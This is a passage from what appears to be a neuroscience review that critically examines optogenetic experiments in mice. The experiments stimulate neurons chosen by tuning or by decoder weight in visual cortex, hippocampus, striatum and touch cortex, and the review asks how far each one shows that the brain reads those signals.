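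The results may also depend on the task. In the tower-counting experiment, where silencing posterior parietal cortex did have an effect, the mice had to add up what they saw over time, while the mice with the wheel could compare two patterns in view at the same time.

In the wheel task, the strength of an area's visual signal was a good guide to its causal role, but the strength of its movement signal was not. The same rule would have failed in VIP, where neurons discriminate headings as well as those in MSTd. Ranking the two areas by how well single neurons encode the stimulus would have wrongly predicted that silencing VIP would impair the monkeys about as much as silencing MSTd.

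## Activating mouse neurons chosen by their tuning in visual cortex and hippocampus

In mouse primary visual cortex (V1), a neuron that prefers vertical stripes usually sits among neurons that prefer other orientations, whereas neurons in MT are grouped into columns by their tuning. Silencing a patch of mouse V1 or passing current through it therefore affects neurons with different preferences. Two-photon holographic optogenetics can target neurons that share a preference because it excites individually chosen cells.

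The stimulation is still one-sided, as it was in MT. It also does not use the finer weights of a decoder axis, which experimenters have used to choose neurons in the striatum.

### Choosing the cells

Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained mice to lick when stripes drifted in one direction (the Go stimulus) and not to lick when they drifted at right angles to it (the No-Go stimulus). They imaged neurons in layer 2/3, near the surface of V1, while the mice did the task. They represented each frame of about 200 milliseconds as a binary population vector marking which neurons were active. They measured the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, and defined an ensemble from each cluster of similar vectors. The Go ensemble had about 14 neurons and appeared on 88% of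 Go trials, before the mouse licked.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model of how each neuron's activity depended on the others', and selected the members with the most predictive activity and the strongest links to other neurons. They called these pattern-completion neurons because they expected that exciting a few of them would activate the rest.

In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, published the same year, Marshel, Kim and colleagues chose neurons by their tuning alone. They showed mice vertical and horizontal gratings (striped patterns) and grouped the neurons that clearly preferred one or the other. Each ensemble had about 30 neurons in untrained mice and 40 in trained ones, spread over layer 2/3 and the deeper layer 5. For comparison, they drew random ensembles of the same size from the surrounding neurons.

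### How closely the evoked activity resembles vision

Marshel and colleagues first stimulated the ensembles in four untrained mice with no grating on the screen. Activity spread to neurons the laser had not targeted, more often to those that shared the ensemble's preferred orientation than to those that preferred the other one. It spread widely only when they stimulated a critical number of tuned neurons.

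Stray light could produce the same pattern, so for their main analysis the researchers excluded every neuron they had ever stimulated and every neuron close to a target, which together made up nearly half of the recorded cells. They trained a classifier on the remaining neurons' responses to real gratings, then tested it on trials with laser stimulation alone. The classifier chose the right grating far more often when the laser stimulated tuned ensembles than when it stimulated random ones. With random ensembles, the classifier did no better than with no stimulation.

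Abdeladim and colleagues ran a similar test over a larger area of cortex with their holographic mesoscope, a microscope that can image several visual areas at once. In 11 sessions with two mice, they trained a decoder to distinguish four grating orientations from responses in V1 and higher visual areas. They then stimulated groups of V1 neurons that preferred the same orientation while the screen showed no grating. The decoder picked the matching orientation on 31.6% of these trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. When it used only neurons outside V1, the figure was 27.1%.

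Both results are statistically significant, but the first amounts to about seven extra correct answers per hundred trials and the second to about two. The resemblance may be stronger than measured, because the laser interfered with the imaging and the researchers could use only the last part of each response.

The mice in this experiment did not make choices, so the decoder's agreement is not evidence that the brain uses the activity. The agreement shows that w·p is positive for a decoder trained on visually evoked activity, but r·p remains unknown.

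The two teams also disagree about what happens near the stimulated cells. Marshel and colleagues emphasize recruitment of similar neurons. In a separate mapping experiment, Abdeladim and colleagues found that the neurons that responded most reliably were, on balance, suppressed within the stimulated area and excited in other areas. They present the mapping, done in two mice, as a demonstration rather than a settled result. But it raises the possibility that the effect of stimulation can shrink locally and still reach the areas that act on it.

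### Stimulation with a visible grating

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues lowered the contrast of the stripes until trained mice made many mistakes, then excited pattern-completion neurons while the stripes were on the screen. Exciting just two of these neurons was enough to change the mice's performance, measured as the percentage of Go trials with a lick minus the percentage of No-Go trials with a lick.

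| | Faint stripes alone | With stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Licked on Go trials | 76% | 89.5% |
| Licked on No-Go trials | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Performance | 58.3% | 82.6% |
| Active Go neurons when the mouse licked correctly | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Active Go neurons when the mouse missed | 0.9 | 4.4 |

Exciting other members of the Go ensemble did not recruit the rest, so the choice of neurons mattered.

The improvement is large, but extra activity in the Go ensemble explains only part of it. About 10 of the 24 points come from the mice licking less on No-Go trials, and exciting Go neurons should not make a mouse better at withholding licks. Stimulating pattern-completion neurons in the No-Go ensembles did not make those ensembles respond more reliably, so the extra restraint has no obvious explanation in the recordings. The last two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the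 ensemble triggers the lick, because about as many Go neurons were active on trials that the mice missed despite stimulation as on successful trials without it.

In another condition, the researchers excited 6 to 13 neurons from outside the Go ensemble while the mouse saw a clearly visible Go stimulus. The average number of active Go neurons fell from 6.3 to 1.3, and performance fell from 81.5% to 66.8%. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that ensembles can be both necessary and sufficient for the behavior. Necessity is hard to reconcile with their results, because the mice retained most of their performance even though the Go ensemble appeared on only 4.3% of Go trials. They presumably relied on the many V1 neurons outside the small imaged region, or on other visual pathways.

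Marshel and colleagues also found that stimulation helped mice tell faint vertical gratings from faint horizontal ones in a similar Go/No-Go task. At 2 to 5% contrast, exciting the ensemble tuned to the displayed orientation improved discrimination in all six mice tested this way.

### Stimulation with no grating

If mice choose using information from tuned neurons, exciting those neurons should be able to replace the stimulus. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues tested this by exciting two pattern-completion neurons while mice looked at a gray screen. The whole Go ensemble became active on about 5% of these trials. The mice scored 70.8% on those trials and 18.3% when the ensemble responded only partially.

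This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters controlled the laser but not whether the ensemble responded. The same stimulation failed to recall the ensemble on the other 95% of trials. A momentary rise in alertness could have made both recall of the ensemble and the lick more likely. Averaged over all trials, the score would be only about 21%. Only the comparison between stimulation and no stimulation is randomized, and an effect confined to one trial in twenty would be hard to detect there.

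Marshel and colleagues got a much more dependable effect with larger ensembles. Their mice had to lick when the laser excited the ensemble for the Go orientation and not lick when it excited the one for the No-Go orientation. This is a more demanding test than detection, because a mouse that licked whenever it noticed the laser would perform at chance. One of seven mice passed in the first session. After several sessions that paired stimulation with faint gratings, the other six could also tell the two ensembles apart with no grating on the screen. Smaller ensembles in layer 5 worked as well as larger ones in layer 2/3, which suggests that the number of excited cells is a poor measure of a perturbation's strength.

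### Place cells and a remembered location

The hippocampus, a structure below the cortex that supports memory and navigation, poses the same technical problem as mouse V1. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, and neighboring place cells often represent unrelated locations.

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted activation of hippocampal place cells drives memory-guided spatial behavior*, had mice run through a virtual corridor and lick for a reward at a learned location. They imaged the hippocampus to find where each place cell fired, then used holographic stimulation to activate a small number of cells that fired at a chosen location. This biased the mice toward the behavior associated with that location. For example, activating cells for the reward location promoted licking when the mouse was elsewhere.

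The hippocampal experiment extends the test from V1 signals about something on the screen to a signal the brain had constructed about a place the mouse had to remember. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the location signal alone. Cells that fire where a mouse expects a reward could also carry information about the reward or about licking, in which case exciting them would change all of these signals at once.

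### One push, opposite effects

So far, exciting tuned neurons has mostly moved behavior in the expected direction. Russell, Fişek and colleagues (2024) tested whether it always does in *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*. Mice licked when a patch of drifting stripes appeared, at contrasts from 1 to 100%. In each of 28 sessions across 12 mice, the researchers found about 20 V1 neurons that preferred the same orientation and set the patch to that orientation. On half of the trials with a patch, they excited these neurons for as long as the patch was visible.

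They also split each session's trials into a more engaged half and a less engaged half, based on the mouse's pupil size and how much its V1 neurons fired in step just before each trial. They used these two measures because mice detected faint patches more often when their pupils were large and their V1 neurons fired less in step. Mice still did the task well in the less engaged half.

When the mice were more engaged, stimulation made them better at detecting patches of 2% contrast and worse at detecting patches of 10% contrast. When they were less engaged, it had no reliable effect at any contrast.

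Electrical stimulation in MT had about the same effect as adding a fixed amount of motion to the stimulus, so it shifted the whole choice curve sideways. The stimulation in V1 flattened the curve without moving its midpoint. Adding a fixed amount of contrast could not reproduce this effect, because the amount would have to be positive at 2% contrast and negative at 10%.

The formula r·p can accommodate this, but neither term stays fixed:

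change in behavior = r(state) · p(light, contrast)

The dependence of p on contrast shows up in the neurons that the laser did not target. Stimulation suppressed them on average. Those most similar to the targets lost more activity as the contrast rose, while dissimilar ones showed no such trend. In the engaged state, each target's fluorescence rose by about 0.81 units, or 16 units for 20 targets. The other neurons lost only 0.005 units each, but with nearly 2,800 neurons recorded per session, the losses total roughly 14 units. Fluorescence is an imperfect measure of spiking, and downstream areas may not weight all neurons equally. Still, with gains and losses this close, heavier suppression of the neurons that signal the patch could easily make the net effect of stimulation harmful.

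Engagement changes p too, but probably not enough to explain the missing effect. When the mice were less engaged, the targets responded less strongly, by 0.68 units instead of 0.81, while the average suppression of the other neurons stayed the same. With a fixed readout, the weaker excitation should have offset less of the suppression, so stimulation should have impaired detection of the 10% patches at least as much as when the mice were engaged, but it had no reliable effect. More likely, r itself shrank, meaning that the rest of the brain gave these neurons less weight. Russell and colleagues suggest that less engaged mice may rely more on pathways outside the cortex, such as the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that processes visual information and helps coordinate movement.

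A result such as "20 neurons improve detection" therefore holds for a particular contrast and state of the animal. Averaging over contrasts and states could have hidden the effect, much as averaging over whole sessions could have hidden the effect of suppressing MT. The gains in the 2019 experiments also came with faint stimuli, as Russell and colleagues would expect.

The critical number of neurons in Marshel and colleagues' experiment also means that the effect per unit of push is not constant. If activity spreads widely only above a threshold, doubling a push may do nothing unless the doubled push crosses that threshold. The first-order formula describes the slope at one operating point, and these experiments show that the slope can change with the size of the push, the stimulus and the state of the animal.

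### Learning to detect the laser

A mouse can also learn to respond to stimulation unrelated to normal vision. Dalgleish, Russell and Packer (2020) recount that animals can detect light-driven activity in dozens to hundreds of cortical neurons, and even strong electrical stimulation of a single neuron. If an experiment rewards a mouse for responding to the laser, the mouse may succeed by using a readout that the training created rather than one it already had.

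Akitake, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Amplified cortical neural responses as animals learn to use novel activity patterns*, measured how large the effect of practice can be. They first trained mice to release a lever when a small visual stimulus appeared. They then paired the stimulus with light shone on a patch of V1, which excited neurons regardless of their tuning, and faded out the stimulus until only the light remained. Within a few days, the mice responded to the light alone.

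The mice kept improving. In one mouse, the light power needed for reliable detection fell from 0.35 to 0.058 milliwatts over about ten sessions. After some 90 sessions it was 0.0002 milliwatts, nearly 2,000 times less than at the start. When the researchers moved the light to another part of V1, the mice did not respond, so they had learned to detect activity at one site rather than a visible flash.

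Learning also changed V1's response to the light. Over the first six sessions, the power the mice needed fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the response to a fixed amount of light grew by a factor of about 1.7. The response did not grow in mice that received similar stimulation without having to respond to it. In terms of the formula, training increased the p produced by the same light. Behavior improved more than the response grew, so r may have changed too, though Akitake and colleagues caution that the light-sensitive proteins may saturate and distort the comparison. The neurons' responses to visual stimuli did not change on average, so ordinary recordings of visual tuning would not have revealed this learning.

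Among the experiments in this section, Marshel and colleagues' is the most vulnerable to this problem. They rewarded and punished mice on laser-only trials exactly as they did for the matching gratings, and most of their mice succeeded only after the paired sessions. The spread of activity to similarly tuned neurons also grew over that period, much like the amplification Akitake and colleagues saw.

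The control experiments partly address this problem. Random ensembles came with the same rewards, but only one of six mice could tell them apart right after the paired sessions. Three mice also distinguished new tuned ensembles of cells the laser had never targeted, and a fourth succeeded even though the researchers had never paired its new ensembles with a grating. These mice had evidently not memorized particular sets of cells. But a new ensemble for vertical stripes probably recruits many of the same vertical-preferring neurons as the old one, so training could still have strengthened the readout of that whole group. In the trained mice, the laser also activated a larger share of the neurons in tuned ensembles than in random ones, which gave the tuned ensembles an advantage unrelated to their tuning.

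Akitake and colleagues offer another reason why random ensembles fared badly. Mice in Dalgleish and colleagues' experiment could detect the activation of about 40 neurons in touch cortex, even when the set of cells changed. Those mice had first trained with broad light that excited far more neurons, whereas Marshel and colleagues' mice had not. Perhaps any small group of neurons can drive behavior once strong stimulation has taught the animal what to notice. If so, the advantage of tuned ensembles partly reflects how easily mice learn to use them, and not only how their brains already used them.

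Carrillo-Reid and colleagues' mice learned the task from visual stimuli, so they are less likely to have used the laser stimulation itself as a cue. Stimulation during Go trials could still have come to signal that licking would be rewarded, but the disruption condition is evidence against this, because it also added laser stimulation to Go trials and the mice licked less. Robinson and colleagues' mice had also learned the reward's location from the virtual corridor, not from the laser.

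Russell and colleagues trained their mice on visual stimuli too. Patches appeared at unpredictable times, and most laser pulses came with one, so a mouse that noticed the laser could have used it as a signal to lick. This cue would have helped most at 1% contrast, where the patch was nearly invisible, but stimulation did not improve detection there. A learned cue also would not explain the impaired detection of patches at 10% contrast.

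## Striatal neurons chosen by decoder weight strengthen the matching movement

In the V1 and hippocampus experiments, researchers mostly chose neurons by what each one responded to. A neuron's decoder weight also depends on the other neurons the decoder uses. *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* (Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues, 2025) used decoder weights to choose which neurons to excite in the mouse striatum. The researchers measured how the stimulation changed both the decoder's output and the animal's behavior, which makes this one of the most direct tests of a decoder axis.

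### Two actions with the same muscles

The striatum is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures involved in movement and reward learning. On the traditional view, the striatum makes movements more vigorous and strengthens those that earn rewards, but does not control their details. Different parts of the striatum serve different parts of the body, so a decoder that tells licking from reaching might detect only which body part is moving.

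Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues therefore made the two actions as similar as they could. A mouse with its head held still pushed or pulled a fixed joystick with its right forepaw while sensors measured the force. The mouse acted without a cue and got sugar water for pushes or pulls that were strong and long enough. Recordings from four forelimb muscles showed that both actions tensed opposing muscles together. Most of the muscle activity was common to the two actions, but the pattern still differed reliably between them.

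The researchers imaged up to about 200 neurons at a time through a thin lens implanted above the striatum. They studied medium spiny neurons, the striatum's main cell type. These come in two kinds, D1 and D2, which are named after their dopamine receptors and mixed together in the tissue. In the classical account, D1 neurons promote movement and D2 neurons suppress it.

### The decoder

The decoder was a linear support vector machine. Like Fisher's discriminant, it computes a weighted sum, w·x, which here means "push" above a cutoff and "pull" below it. To find the weights, however, it looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the push trials and the pull trials. The width of the gap is 2/|w|, so the method minimizes

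½|w|² + C × (total penalty)

Each trial inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary adds to the penalty, and the constant C sets how much these trials count. Trials far from the boundary on the correct side do not affect the weights.

For each trial, x was the neurons' activity averaged over five imaging frames (about 167 milliseconds) around peak force. The decoder predicted the action well above chance on held-out trials, and did so as well from D1 neurons as from D2 neurons.

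A decoder like this could pick up on licking or reward expectation instead of the movement, but it still worked when the researchers matched pushes and pulls for force, duration and licking. It also worked in mutant mice that lacked part of a receptor needed for learning in the striatum. These mice never learned which action earned the reward, but their neurons distinguished the two actions as well as normal mice's neurons did.

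### One session, step by step

The researchers first imaged the neurons in an earlier session, to locate them and label them as D1 or D2. The stimulation session then went as follows:

1. The mouse pushed and pulled without stimulation, and the researchers fitted the decoder to these trials.
2. They took the neurons with the largest positive weights as the push ensemble and those with the largest negative weights as the pull ensemble. The two ensembles were equal in size, with 4 to 11 neurons each. The average was 6.7 over 21 sessions in ten mice. Each session targeted either D1 or D2 neurons.
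3. When the mouse's force crossed 3 grams, the laser started within about 2 milliseconds and excited one ensemble for 100 milliseconds.
4. The researchers varied both the action that triggered the laser (push or pull) and the pattern of stimulation (push ensemble, pull ensemble or none). This gave six conditions, which they mixed within the session.

Stimulation made the targeted ensemble more active than the other ensemble and the untargeted neurons. Stimulating the push ensemble raised the decoder's output, w·x, and stimulating the pull ensemble lowered it. The researchers could therefore move the output in either direction using excitation alone, which avoids the difficulty of suppressing neurons with a laser.

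### Only the matching ensemble adds force

To measure the effect on behavior, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues compared stimulated trials with nearby unstimulated ones. They lined up the force traces so that the mouse was pressing about equally hard at the start of stimulation and over the 100 milliseconds before it.

Exciting the push ensemble during a push, or the pull ensemble during a pull, significantly increased the force by the end of the stimulation. Exciting the ensemble for the other action had no significant effect, and the difference between matching and mismatched stimulation was significant. These results held for both D1 neurons (12 sessions in nine mice) and D2 neurons (nine sessions in five mice).

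The effect is probably small. The paper's main text gives its direction and significance at the 5% level, but not its size in grams. In an earlier conference abstract, *Optical interrogation of striatal ensembles during a minimal motor task*, Peterka, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2024) described the stimulation as "seemingly leading to small, but perceptible, changes in action". The samples are also small. Each session contributed one data point for pushes and one for pulls, so the D2 result is based on 18 points from five mice.

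The D2 result contradicts the classical account, in which exciting these neurons should have weakened the movement. Earlier experiments supporting that account excited push and pull D2 neurons together, which could hide what each group does. The two cell types may still have different roles, since the force changed sooner when the laser excited D1 neurons.

### What the mismatched ensemble rules out

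Stimulation can change a movement for reasons unrelated to the decoder. It might make any movement more vigorous, as the traditional view of the striatum predicts, or it might startle the mouse. Such general effects should appear whichever ensemble is stimulated. The push and pull ensembles had the same number and type of neurons, in the same small area of tissue, with decoder weights of similar size. This is a closer match than Marshel and colleagues had with their random ensembles in V1.

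Each ensemble also served as its own control. Suppose the push ensemble responds more strongly to light and adds 2 units of force to either movement, while the pull ensemble adds 1. Matching and mismatched stimulation then both add an average of 1.5 units across pushes and pulls. The averages differ only if the effect depends on the combination of ensemble and movement.

The mice are unlikely to have learned to respond to the laser, which was a serious concern in some of the V1 experiments. They trained for three weeks without stimulation and then had about two stimulation sessions each. The force also changed within 100 milliseconds, so they had little time to notice the laser and react.

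Reinforcement seems unlikely to explain this effect, although stimulating the striatum can act like a reward. In *Striatal modulation supports policy-specific reinforcement and not action selection*, researchers briefly stimulated striatal neurons whenever a mouse stopped walking or turned left. The mice then performed that action more often, whichever side of the brain was stimulated. But reinforcement affects later actions, whereas Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues saw a change in the action under way. They also mixed stimulated and unstimulated trials, so a gradual strengthening of pushes or pulls would have affected both.

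### Why the mismatched ensemble did not weaken the action

Exciting the push ensemble strengthened pushes but had no significant effect on pulls. The result would have been different under the simplest readout, in which force (positive for pushes, negative for pulls) is a fixed weighted sum, r·x, with positive weights on push neurons and negative weights on pull neurons. Exciting the push ensemble would then add the same amount of push force whatever the mouse was doing, so it would strengthen pushes and weaken pulls equally.

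One explanation is that r depends on the ongoing action, so that the circuits that receive striatal output respond to push neurons only during a push. Alternatively, the same light may produce a larger p in the matching ensemble, because those neurons are already receiving excitatory input and need less stimulation to fire. The published check on the neurons' responses does not distinguish between these explanations, because it groups trials by which ensemble the laser excited and not by what the mouse was doing. Reanalyzing the raw recordings, which Vaz made public in *Holographic stimulation of neuronal ensembles in striatum*, might do so.

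Two effects could also cancel when the action is mismatched. If stimulation adds 1 unit of force to any action, and the fixed readout adds 1 unit to a matching action and subtracts 1 from a mismatched one, the total change is 2 units for the matching action and 0 for the mismatched one. The two effects would have to be about equal in both D1 and D2 neurons, which seems like too much of a coincidence.

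Mismatched stimulation also creates an unusual pattern of activity, with push neurons firing strongly in the middle of a pull. In Jazayeri and Afraz's scheme, a null result from such an off-manifold perturbation is weak evidence. The mismatched ensemble is still a very good control for general effects of stimulation, but its null result does not show that push neurons cannot oppose a pull.

### Force, not choice

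The laser started only after the force had crossed 3 grams, when the mouse had already begun to push or pull. The experiment could therefore test whether the ensembles influence an action's force, but not whether they determine which action the mouse chooses. A 2026 version of *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* concludes that the striatum "specifies and controls ongoing actions in real time". The stimulation supports the claim about control, at least for force, but the evidence that the striatum specifies the action still comes mostly from the recordings.

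Other work gives reason to expect fast effects on a movement already under way. Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, perturbed the substantia nigra pars reticulata, the main output nucleus of the basal ganglia, while mice reached with a forelimb. A 12.5-millisecond burst of activity made the reach faster and changed its path without changing the sequence of movements. A pause of the same length was enough to abort the movement.

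Starting a movement is a stronger test than adding force to one. In *Targeted stimulation of motor cortex neural ensembles drives learned movements*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report starting movements in mice trained to press a lever by stimulating ensembles selected for their activity during the task. An experiment in mouse touch cortex shifted a choice decoder's output without changing what the mice chose.

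### How close the stimulation came to the decoder axis

Exciting a few push neurons only approximates a push along w, which would suppress the pull neurons too. Suppose that a decoder uses 20 neurons with weights of equal size, half of them positive, and that the laser raises the activity of seven positive neurons equally. The cosine of the angle between p and w is

7 / (√7 × √20) = 0.59

This corresponds to an angle of 54 degrees. With 100 neurons in the decoder, the cosine falls to 0.26 and the angle grows to 75 degrees. Most of the push then lies in directions that don't change the decoder's output but may affect the rest of the brain.

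The selection was also coarser than "largest weights" suggests. According to the methods section, the researchers counted the push-weighted and pull-weighted neurons and made both ensembles as large as the smaller group. They therefore included every neuron in the smaller group based only on the sign of its weight, regardless of the weight's size.

The chosen neurons' tuning matched their decoder weights, since the push ensemble was more active during pushes and the pull ensemble during pulls. Neuron 2 in the earlier two-neuron example lacked this match because its weight came entirely from canceling noise. The striatal experiment therefore shows that r overlaps with the part of the decoder axis that agrees with the encoding direction. It doesn't show whether the brain uses the weights that make a decoder differ from a simple comparison of averages. Experimenters could test this by comparing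 ensembles with equal tuning but different decoder weights. If the ensemble with larger weights added more force, the weights would have some causal meaning beyond the tuning.

### Preparing an action and carrying it out

The striatum also carries information about an action before it starts. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues could predict a push or a pull from activity in the half second before the force crossed 3 grams, even when the mouse had done neither during that time. They fitted a separate decoder to each of several moments and named four of the resulting dimensions: "early preparation" (140 milliseconds before the crossing), "late preparation" (70 milliseconds before), the crossing itself, and "force peak", which they also call the execution dimension.

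The angle between the force-peak decoder and the others shrank as the crossing approached. A large angle is weak evidence on its own that preparation is orthogonal to execution, as the researchers describe it. Two random directions in a space of 100 neurons are typically within about 6 degrees of a right angle, and noise in the fitted weights can widen the angle between two decoders even if the underlying signals are the same. Stronger evidence comes from the decoders' accuracy, because before the movement, a decoder fitted to that moment predicted the action better than one fitted to the crossing. Activity also peaked first along the early preparation dimension, then along each of the others in order, and different neurons contributed most at each stage.

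Separate dimensions for preparation and execution would let a mouse prepare a push without pushing. Suppose force depends on the summed activity of two neurons, so r = (1, 1). If preparation raises one neuron's activity by 1 unit and lowers the other's by 1, the sum stays at zero. Execution could then raise the activity of both neurons and produce force.

The researchers tested only execution. They chose the ensembles with the force-peak decoder and excited them after the movement had begun, so exciting preparation neurons may have a different effect or none. Preparation neurons would be the natural target for trying to turn a push into a pull, but the laser would have to start before the mouse moves. In a task without cues, a force threshold would trigger the laser too late, so neural activity would have to trigger it.

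A cue would make the timing easier, but it might also change how the striatum prepares the action. Klee, Fernando-Peiris and colleagues (2026) imaged the striatum while mice pressed a lever either spontaneously or after a cue (*Shared striatal neurons exhibit context-specific dynamics for internally and externally driven actions*). The same neurons encoded the press in both cases, but the population's activity before the movement differed. A preparation dimension fitted to spontaneous pushes and pulls may therefore be the wrong one to stimulate when a cue prompts the action.

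## Moving a choice decoder in mouse touch cortex without changing the choice

*A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*, by Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues (2025), describes a system that estimates during a trial which way an animal's decision is going, so that experimenters can try to change it before the animal acts. While a mouse felt sandpaper with its whiskers, a decoder used activity in its touch cortex to predict whether it would answer correctly, and the prediction determined which neurons a laser excited. The stimulation shifted the decoder's output, but the researchers saw no change in what the mice chose. In the striatum, by contrast, shifting a decoder's output had strengthened the matching movement.

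### Predicting errors before they happen

On each trial, the researchers moved smooth or rough sandpaper into the mouse's whiskers. The mouse felt it for about two seconds, until a tone sounded, and then licked one of two spouts to report the texture. A microscope recorded the fluorescence of roughly 150 to 300 neurons in layer 2/3.

The first 150 trials had no stimulation, and the researchers used them to fit one decoder for each texture that separated correct trials from incorrect ones. For a given texture, correct and incorrect licks go to different spouts, so each decoder axis is a choice axis fitted with the stimulus held fixed.

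In later trials, the software computed the decoder's output, w·x, on five frames between 600 and 433 milliseconds before the tone. If the decoder predicted an error, the laser could briefly excite neurons that preferred the texture the mouse was feeling (PhotoBoost). If it predicted a correct answer, the laser could excite neurons that preferred the other texture (PhotoDisrupt). Some trials with each prediction had no stimulation and served as controls.

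| Decoder's prediction | Ensemble excited | Average trials per texture per session |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Presented texture | 26 |
| Error | None | 20 |
| Correct | Other texture | 21 |
| Correct | None | 18 |

These counts are based on the paper's methods section, which reports stimulation on 54% of the predicted-correct trials, but the main text reports one third.

Control trials need to have the same prediction as the boosted trials. A mouse about to make an error may already be less attentive, so comparing boosted trials with all other trials would mix the effect of the laser with the effect of the mouse's state.

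Zhang and colleagues compared stimulated and control trials in 50 conditions for PhotoBoost and 47 for PhotoDisrupt, from seven mice. A condition appears to be one texture in one session. The two kinds of stimulation moved activity along the choice axis in different directions, but the researchers observed no change in behavior with either.

The shift in the decoder's output mainly confirms that the laser excited the targeted neurons. The decoder used neurons that responded to the textures, and the stimulated ensembles came from the same group. Exciting these cells would change the output, w·x, even if no other neuron responded. Marshel and colleagues avoided this problem in V1 by testing their classifier only on neurons the laser had never targeted.

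### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

With 26 boosted trials and 20 controls, the difference in accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the conditions are independent, averaging over 50 of them reduces this to about 2 points, and a true average improvement of 6 points would reach significance about four times in five. The figure for PhotoDisrupt is similar. Because many conditions came from the same mouse, the real sensitivity was probably somewhat lower.

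The experiment could therefore have detected a moderate average effect but not a small one. How much we can conclude about the PhotoBoost stimulation depends on how accurate the decoder's predictions were. The decoder predicted errors on 54% of trials, which is a lot for trained mice. If the mice were right 70% of the time, then even if the decoder caught every error, 24 of every 54 predicted errors would have been correct without stimulation, and a boost cannot improve those. To raise accuracy on the predicted-error trials by 6 points, the laser would have had to turn about one real error in ten into a correct answer.

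To check whether poor predictions explained the null result, Zhang and colleagues fitted another decoder after the experiment, using activity from just before the stimulation. They sorted the trials by the texture this decoder predicted and by whether the laser had excited the smooth ensemble, the rough ensemble or neither. Behavior did not clearly differ among the six groups. They concluded that the null result was likely due to the choice of neurons, their number or the timing.

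This check is useful because it compares the smooth and rough ensembles directly, but it is less useful for judging the decoder because the new one relied on the same kind of activity from the same neurons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choice signals in this area are sparse and hard to capture with a simple linear model.

The decoder may also have detected something other than the choice. *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* (2024) reports that signals about the animal's state, its choice and the stimulus coexist in the superficial layers of mouse touch cortex. An engaged mouse makes fewer errors, so a decoder trained to separate correct from incorrect trials could partly detect engagement. Comparing the two decoders could help distinguish engagement from choice. An engagement signal would have the same sign in both, while a signal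 for licking left would have opposite signs because left is correct for one texture and wrong for the other.

Low engagement could also weaken the boost. Russell and colleagues found no reliable effect of exciting V1 neurons in less engaged mice, and predicted errors may have come disproportionately from periods of low engagement. This would not explain the null result for PhotoDisrupt, which the researchers applied when the mouse seemed likely to answer correctly.

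### Neurons for the texture and neurons for the decision

In 2022, Buetfering, Zhang and colleagues had reported a different result from the same laboratory. They also imaged layer 2/3 of touch cortex while mice discriminated textures. They found small, intermingled populations of "stimulus neurons", which encoded the texture regardless of what the mouse did, and "decision neurons", which encoded the choice regardless of the texture. The decision neurons' coding developed as the mice learned the task, and was inconclusive on trials when the mouse failed to respond. Exciting decision neurons during the task improved the mice's performance.

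The way the 2025 experiment selected its targets may explain why the results differ. Zhang and colleagues measured each neuron's texture preference on correct trials only. On those trials the texture and the choice always go together, so the two types of neuron look alike:

| | Smooth, correct lick | Smooth, wrong lick | Rough, correct lick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus neuron for "smooth" | Active | Active | Quiet |
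| Decision neuron for "smooth" | Active | Quiet | Quiet |

Both neurons would join the smooth ensemble, because they differ only on error trials. If the brain bases its decision mainly on decision neurons, the laser would target many cells that contribute little to the choice. For example, if one in five neurons in an ensemble of 20 were a decision neuron, only four would be useful.

The choice decoder uses error trials, so it should give more weight to decision neurons, except where stimulus neurons help it cancel noise. But the researchers chose their targets by the neurons' preference on correct trials and by whether the laser could activate them, whereas Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues had chosen theirs in the striatum by decoder weight. The stimulation moved activity far enough along the choice axis to change the decoder's output, but most of the change in activity may have been in other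 directions.

The 2022 result is evidence that activity in these superficial layers can affect how mice perform the task. The evidence for an instructive signal, in Panzeri and colleagues' sense, would be stronger if exciting neurons for the wrong answer made mice choose that answer more often. PhotoDisrupt comes close to this test, but its ensembles probably mixed the two types of neuron.

### When the number of neurons mattered more than their tuning

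In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024) stimulated the same layers in a different task. They moved the whiskers on both sides of a mouse's face and rewarded it for reporting which side moved more. Some mice had to lick toward that side and others away from it, so the researchers could distinguish a bias toward reporting one side's whiskers from a bias toward licking in one direction.

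The researchers first confirmed that touch cortex affected the choice. When the whisker movements were hard to tell apart, weak light that excited neurons indiscriminately in one hemisphere made mice report the whiskers on the opposite side 17 percentage points more often. Silencing the same area reduced those reports by 20 points, but had no effect if it began 100 milliseconds after the whisker movement. Shifts of this size would have been obvious in the texture experiment.

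Gauld and colleagues then used holographic stimulation in a version of the task with a delay before the response. In each of 52 sessions across 13 mice, they selected two groups of 30 neurons. One group preferred the whiskers on the side opposite the imaged hemisphere, and the other preferred those on the same side. About 19 neurons in each group responded to the stimulation. They delivered the stimulation at the same time as the touch, unlike in the texture task.

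| Whisker stimulus plus | Reports of the opposite side's whiskers |
|---|---|
| No laser | 56% |
| Group leaning toward the opposite side | 56% |
| Group leaning toward the same side | 58% |

Neither group changed the mice's choices on average. By the same calculation as before, the comparison could have detected an average shift of about 5 points.

However, the laser stimulation was a weak test of tuning. Few neurons responded strongly to both whisker stimulation and the laser, so most of the activated cells had no significant preference for either side. Gauld and colleagues measured preference on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means none. Neurons that clearly preferred one side averaged 0.72, and those that clearly preferred the other averaged 0.31. The two activated groups differed by only 0.083, about a fifth of that 0.41 difference.

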